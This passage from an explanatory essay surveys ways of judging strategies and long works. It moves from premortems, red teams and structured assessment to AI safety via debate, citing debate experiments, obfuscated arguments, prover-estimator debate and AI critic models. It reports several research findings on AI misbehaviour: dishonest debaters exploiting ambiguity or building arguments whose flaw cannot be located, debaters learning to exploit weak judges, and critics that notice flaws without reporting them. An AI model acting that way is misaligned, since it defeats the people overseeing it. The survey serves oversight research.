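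- *Feasibility*: the company has the money, people and skills to carry it out.

An inconsistent strategy often shows in daily work. If the same disputes between departments continue after the people involved have changed, Rumelt suspects the strategy rather than the staff. The strategy may also be inconsistent if one department's success counts as another's failure, or if managers keep sending operating problems to the top for policy decisions. Employees can detect a fault in the overall strategy from these signs in their own part of the company, but only once it has begun to cause trouble.

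Consonance concerns whether a strategy fits its purpose. Rumelt says managers focused on beating their rivals tend to miss threats to the whole industry, as when flat screens threatened every maker of older computer displays. Managers may also need to consider trends together, since supermarkets became possible only when shoppers had both refrigerators and cars.

A strategy's feasibility also depends on how well departments coordinate. A maker of standard office furniture may have a good sales force and a good factory but be unable to sell modular office systems because the two don't work together closely enough.

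Rumelt supports the tests with reasoning and business examples rather than a study of whether they predict success. Mind Tools, a management training site, says a strategy that passes all four tests is not guaranteed to succeed but is better placed than one with a known flaw.

### A checklist for national strategies

Governments face similar problems, with more agencies and less agreement about the goals. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, proposed six characteristics of a sound national strategy. A strategy should explain:

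- its purpose, scope and method
- the problem and its risks
- its goals, activities and measures of performance
- its costs and where resources should go
- who is responsible for what, and how they will coordinate
- how it relates to other strategies and to plans at lower levels of government.

The GAO compared seven national strategies related to terrorism against this list. Most addressed the six characteristics at least partly, but none covered every element of either resources or integration with other plans. A reader can often check an item by looking for the relevant passage, and the list helps reveal omissions.

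A strategy can contain all six and still not hold together, for example if it gives two agencies clear roles and separate budgets for programs that work against each other. The GAO compared what the documents contained and did not measure whether the more complete strategies achieved better results.

### What premortems measured

Checklists help people find known kinds of fault. To look for other kinds, a team can hold a *premortem*, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the team then reads them out and improves the plan. Because everyone has been told to assume failure, people can mention doubts without seeming disloyal.

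Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events, and varied whether the events were in the past or the future and whether they were certain or only possible. Certainty affected the reasons people gave, while placing the event in the past or future made little difference. This gives some support for telling a team that the project *has* failed. In a 2007 article, Klein cited the study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the study measured the number and kind of reasons, not whether they were correct.

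Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested premortems more directly in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment did not show how much confidence the plan deserved or whether the premortem found its real flaws. A premortem could also lower a team's confidence in a good strategy.

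### Red teams and war games

A *red team* is a group assigned to attack a plan, often by thinking as a rival would. Most reports on red teams in companies and armed forces are testimony from people who have worked with them. Researchers have run experiments on a simpler version, *devil's advocacy*, in which someone has to argue against a proposal.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company in a case study. Raters judged that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together, which matters when people have to carry out a strategy for years. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought more originally when someone really disagreed with them than when someone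 played devil's advocate. Both studies used short exercises and did not test whether a long-term strategy later succeeded.

In a *war game*, people act as the two sides and respond to each other's moves. This can reveal faults that reading the strategy can't, such as relying on the rival to do nothing. The best evidence for this advantage comes from Kesten Green's 2002 study, which described six real conflicts and asked people to predict the decisions that ended them. People using their own judgment were right 28 percent of the time, and specialists in game theory 37 percent. When people acted out the roles, the outcome matched the real one in 64 percent of cases. The study tested predictions of what others would do, which is only one part of judging a strategy.

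The sponsors of a war game can also set aside its results. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise held by the US military in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organizers restored the ships and later restricted what his side could do. They wanted to use the remaining time to test other ideas, which is reasonable for a training exercise, but the changes made the final result weaker evidence about the American plan.

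### Scores first, verdict last

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the *Mediating Assessments Protocol* in 2019 to stop an early impression from determining the final decision. A board considering an acquisition first lists the few factors that matter, such as the target's finances, its technology and how well the two companies would work together. Different people assess each factor separately, using evidence, and score it against comparable cases. The board discusses the scores one at a time and forms an overall view only at the end.

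The protocol resembles a rubric, except that the board ends with an overall judgment, which can allow for interactions between the criteria.

Most of the evidence comes from hiring. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Daniel Kahneman had tried a structured interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, then closed their eyes and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the overall score did just as well as the sum. So the overall judgment became useful after interviewers had assessed the parts.

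An employer can compare the scores of hundreds of recruits with how they later perform, but a board makes few acquisitions, and these differ in many ways. Results from hiring may therefore not carry over to acquisitions. Kahneman and colleagues offered no controlled trial of the protocol on business strategies.

The protocol also doesn't specify what counts as one proposal. If the factory's board used it to assess flexible machines alone, the board would still make the wrong decision, even with careful scores. Somebody first has to suggest judging the machines and the larger range together.

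### Language models as judges of strategy

Language models make it possible to compare hundreds of strategies with little effort, which makes it easier to judge combinations that no department would propose. Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models agree with human experts about business models, or descriptions of how a company would make money. They used two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and one entered in a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts' rankings. Using material from a start-up accelerator and a competition, Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim (2024) also found that language models could evaluate strategies about as well as investors.

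A model that agrees with experts could replace some of their work, but the model and the experts could both be wrong. Both may favour clearly written plans, for example. The models in both studies are also more than two years old.

Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde (2026) tested predictions against real outcomes. They had language models compare 30 technology projects in pairs and predict which would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money and had all launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. For the human evaluators, who included 346 experienced managers and three trained investors, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.45.

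This is strong evidence that a model can beat people at one kind of business forecast, although 30 projects is a small sample. But a Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, and its success depends on whether the public likes the offer. A project can raise a lot of money and then fail because its promised price doesn't cover the cost of making the product. To test whether models can spot that kind of fault, researchers would have to follow the projects for years afterward, or give the models strategies with known conflicts between their parts.

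## Can debate expose a flaw in a work the judge has not read?

A board with no time to read a 300-page strategy could have two AI systems read it and argue about it. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

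"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or temperatures, because good debaters follow a single line of argument to a point where they still disagree, and the judge has to settle only that point.

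When a work is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues tried this with pictures of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge. With six pixels picked at random, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When two debaters picked the six pixels, each trying to make the judge choose a different digit, the judge identified 88.9 percent.

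Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. For large works, whether the claim is true depends a good deal on the kind of flaw.

### Two quotations or ten subtotals

Suppose a debater says that a novel contradicts itself, and quotes chapter 2, where the heroine's brother dies, and chapter 31, where he arrives at dinner. The two quotations prove the contradiction unless the book explains his return somewhere. The opponent has read the book and wants to win, so if chapter 20 reveals that the brother faked his death, the opponent will quote it. If the opponent offers no explanation, the book probably doesn't contain one.

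Suppose 40 statements in a novel put events in an impossible loop, with each event happening before the next and the last happening before the first. The debater attacking the novel would have to quote all 40 to prove the contradiction. But if the debater defending it first has to date every event, the attacker needs to quote only one statement, because any set of dates will conflict with at least one of them.

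Debaters can find the error in a wrong total by repeatedly halving the list of items. Suppose a budget has 1,024 items and its author claims that they add up to 500,000 euros. The true total is 512,000, because item 700 costs 13,000 and the author has counted it as 1,000. The attacker disputes the total, so the author must give subtotals for items 1 to 512 and for items 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to 500,000. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the attacker picks the second, which includes item 700. The author then splits items 513 to 1,024 in the same way. After ten rounds only item 700 is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge checks its invoice.

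If the total is correct, an honest author can give correct subtotals at every level, and the attacker loses whichever half they dispute. The subtotals can also serve as a certificate, but then someone has to check all 1,023 sums. Debate needs only ten because the attacker knows where the error is. If the attacker doesn't know, checking every sum is safer.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a huge limit, and they place it in a more general theory. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q. A judge who checks a single answer x can settle questions of the form

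there is an x such that H(q, x) is true.

With a reply y from the opponent, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

This means Alice can say something that survives every possible reply. Further rounds add further layers of statement and reply. Problems whose answers can be checked quickly belong to a class called NP. With enough rounds, debate can solve problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than NP, which includes finding the winner of a Go game with a limited number of moves. The proof assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computing that takes.

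### When the middle of a novel sags

Halving works for a budget because if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. But the middle of a novel can be dull even if none of its chapters is. In the novel about the lighthouse, each of ten repair scenes might be lively on its own, yet the ten together might be tedious. If the attacker has to choose one chapter to dispute, the defender can show that it is well written and win, even though the middle is dull.

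Quotations don't settle the matter either. The attacker can quote a slow page and the defender an exciting one, and the judge learns only that the book contains both. The debaters may also disagree about the standard, which quoting the book can't resolve. The attacker might say that a novel should build tension, and the defender might answer that this one is a meditation and should be slow.

Software architecture raises the same difficulty. Two debaters could agree on every line of Parnas's two index programs and still disagree about which changes users will want.

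Debate can help somewhat by forcing a critic to be specific. In a codebase, the critic can propose a different set of modules and show that a change the company has already planned would affect one module instead of six. The judge can check that claim. For a novel, the critic could offer an edited version without four of the repair scenes. But to prefer that version, the judge would have to read both versions of the middle and know enough of the rest to feel the difference.

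### "Nothing prepares this ending"

Some criticisms are about something missing from the work. Suppose the heroine of a novel shoots her business partner in the last chapter, and the attacker claims that nothing in the book prepares for it. The attacker can't prove this with quotations, because it is a claim about every page, so the defender has to refute it by quoting a single passage that does prepare for the shooting. Unlike Ought's experts, who could reply only with quotations, a debater can also claim that evidence is missing and challenge the opponent to find it.

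The judge then has to decide whether the defender's quotation is enough to show that the novel prepares readers for the shooting. Suppose the quotation is "She checked that the pistol was still in the drawer," from chapter 3. This may be careful preparation, or the pistol may be one of thirty objects in a list that no reader will remember. The attacker can help the judge tell which by quoting the rest of the paragraph. But preparation for a shooting also includes the heroine's character and her growing anger, and the judge can't see from one paragraph how these develop.

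This kind of dispute occurred in an experiment by Parrish and colleagues. The question was what an alien ship in a science-fiction story is mainly concerned about, and the wrong answer was that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. One writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship as saying its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine, but the judge has to decide how much it implies.

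### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters in 2019, mostly on physics puzzles. They report in *Writeup* that free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore made the debaters pick one disputed claim in each round and argue only about that claim in the next.

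This exposed a problem with ambiguous language. Suppose a debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10, so there are five primes up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) If "between" includes 5, the interval does contain two primes, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the interval contains only one. A dishonest debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it.

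In *cross-examination*, the opponent puts the question to a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it consistently says that "between" excludes 5, the opponent attacks the claim that there are two primes. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge that they conflict. An AI debater is easy to copy, but people can only imitate the method, for example by sending a teammate out of the room and later asking them what the claim meant.

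The same method could help with plans. The defender of a strategy might say that "the programme" is fully funded, meaning the pilot, and that "the programme" will reach every region, meaning the national version. A question to a saved copy of the defender would force a commitment to one meaning. Barnes and colleagues thought an evasive debater might still get around the method. It also does little to expose a dull middle in a novel, because a debater can be consistent about the pacing and still be wrong.

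### Judges who could not read the story

Several experiments have tested debate on questions from the QuALITY dataset, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judge chooses between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began by testing a single argument for each answer. They gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with the story. Some workers also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

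*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up study, added counterarguments and gave more carefully selected judges up to five minutes. They answered correctly 72.2 percent of the time after reading the arguments and counterarguments, and 74.8 percent of the time with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both studies measured how much arguments help someone who can search the story, so they provide little evidence about a judge who can't read it at all.

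Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested that situation in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software had verified. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, the researchers used *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

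| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84 | 74 | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78 | 80 | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 76 | 54 | 48 |

In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges of human debates saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average. The team chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so the judges were not just looking up isolated facts. The study is the best evidence that people can reach sound conclusions about a text they haven't read.

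Greater skill seems to help the honest side in debate but not in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. When judges of human debates chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of cases, and the judge had stopped after one round in 25 percent. Better debaters and stricter rules might prevent many of these errors.

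All this depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. A judge can check claims about a codebase in a similar way, by running a test or looking up a line. But a debater arguing over a forecast of what a rival company will do has nothing comparable to quote.

### Questions with an answer key

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Language models served as both debaters and judges on nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy overall. When only the debaters had a source text, most judges also did better with debate than with no help. But every judge, even the weakest, did better when it could read the text itself than with debate.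 When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate gave a small advantage or none.

Debate mainly helped judges who lacked information. This is encouraging for a judge who hasn't read a novel, but less so for one who can read a strategy but not understand it. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. For long works, a fairer baseline may be an AI judge that reads the whole work, since current models can take in an entire novel.

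None of these experiments tested judgments of quality. Each question had an official answer, and the researchers chose questions on which careful readers had agreed. Even so, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study rated about 10 percent of the official answers as completely arguable. In such cases the judges tried to guess what the question's writer had in mind. Judges could not do this when deciding whether a novel's middle drags, because that question has no official answer.

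Researchers could test whether debate exposes structural flaws by planting the flaws themselves, so that the right answer is known. They could take well-regarded novels, alter some by padding the middle third or moving a revelation to the wrong chapter, and ask judges who haven't read the books to decide from a debate whether each one was altered. Such an experiment is hard to find, as is any debate experiment about the quality of a whole novel, codebase or strategy.

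### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly concern short answers and factual claims. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to check 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, one of them correct for each problem. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run, while debate accepted 3. Debate also rejected fewer correct answers than the single judge, 21 compared with 27.7, but that was still over a third of the 58 correct answers. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

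*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests something closer to the review of a finished work. A weaker model judges a stronger model's answers on code and visual puzzles, and in the debate condition the judge also sees a critic's comments on each answer. Debate helped the weaker judges, but they could see the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether debate can replace reading it. The paper also cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared methods of oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

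Unlike most judges of an unfamiliar science-fiction story, real judges also start with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who doubted it judged claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a preregistered study in which people judged arguments written by language models, reached a less hopeful conclusion, stated in its title. A reader's taste in novels is probably at least as hard to set aside as a view about medicine.

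*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests being cautious about using weak models in place of human judges. It also describes recent attempts to train models through debate. Training with a weaker model as the judge made the debaters more accurate in mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

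Debate needs an honest debater who can locate the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how an *obfuscated argument* can prevent this. Such an argument is long and contains a few false steps, and it is built so that both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without knowing what they are. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody has found.

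Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, but they found that debaters could construct similar arguments for all the physics puzzles in their study. The dishonest debater keeps choosing subclaims that sound reasonable and that would be true about half the time if the main answer were wrong. After enough of these, some are false, but nobody has checked which ones.

Suppose a company's ten-year strategy rests on 200 steps of reasoning and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest one could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Checking every step would settle the question, but a judge with time to do that would not need a debate.

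This problem matters less for contradictions in a novel, because a debater who has the text can search it for two conflicting passages. It matters more when debaters know something from experience and have to explain it to an outsider in small steps. An experienced editor may be right that an ending fails but unable to find the faulty step in a clever forty-step defence of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI system's reasoning may be short while a version that people can check is too long for the system to write out.

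### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a reply to this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

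This stops a dishonest prover from benefiting when neither debater can locate the flaw, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99 percent. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰), so it doesn't establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that some of the estimates are wrong, which it can't do without knowing which steps are true.

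However, a dishonest estimator could also give 99 percent to each step of a 100-step argument even when every step is true. The honest prover can object that the figures should be 100 percent, but a judge can hardly detect a difference of one point. The proof therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 necessary steps is unstable. An average is more stable. If a critic claims that most of a novel's 100 scenes are lively, an error of one point in each probability changes the expected share of lively scenes by only one point.

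When arguments are stable, the protocol lets an honest debater win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. It also relies on people giving mostly correct answers to the small questions at the end. An honest prover may still fail to establish a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. Some claims about large works have only unstable arguments, such as the claim that each of 500 components will work with the others.

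### Critics without an opponent

A simpler method, like a debate that stops after the first objection, is to have one model point out flaws and let a person decide. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of short texts. People who saw the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that models can detect a flaw without mentioning it, so a judge can't treat a lack of criticism as proof that a work is sound.

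Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code in 2024. They paid people to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and rewarded the model for finding them. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also found more bugs than the reviewers did.

The critic also invented more problems. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, with fewer false alarms. The researchers could make the critic report more problems, but then more of its reports were false. Newer models can still raise false alarms, as Wan and Chen's strong judge did with harmless inserted passages. A debater defending the work could help, since it has a reason to show that an alleged flaw isn't real.

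A person can usually check a reported bug by reading the lines in question. The OpenAI team worked mainly on short answers and on errors a critic can point to in one place. They left errors spread across many parts of an answer for future work.
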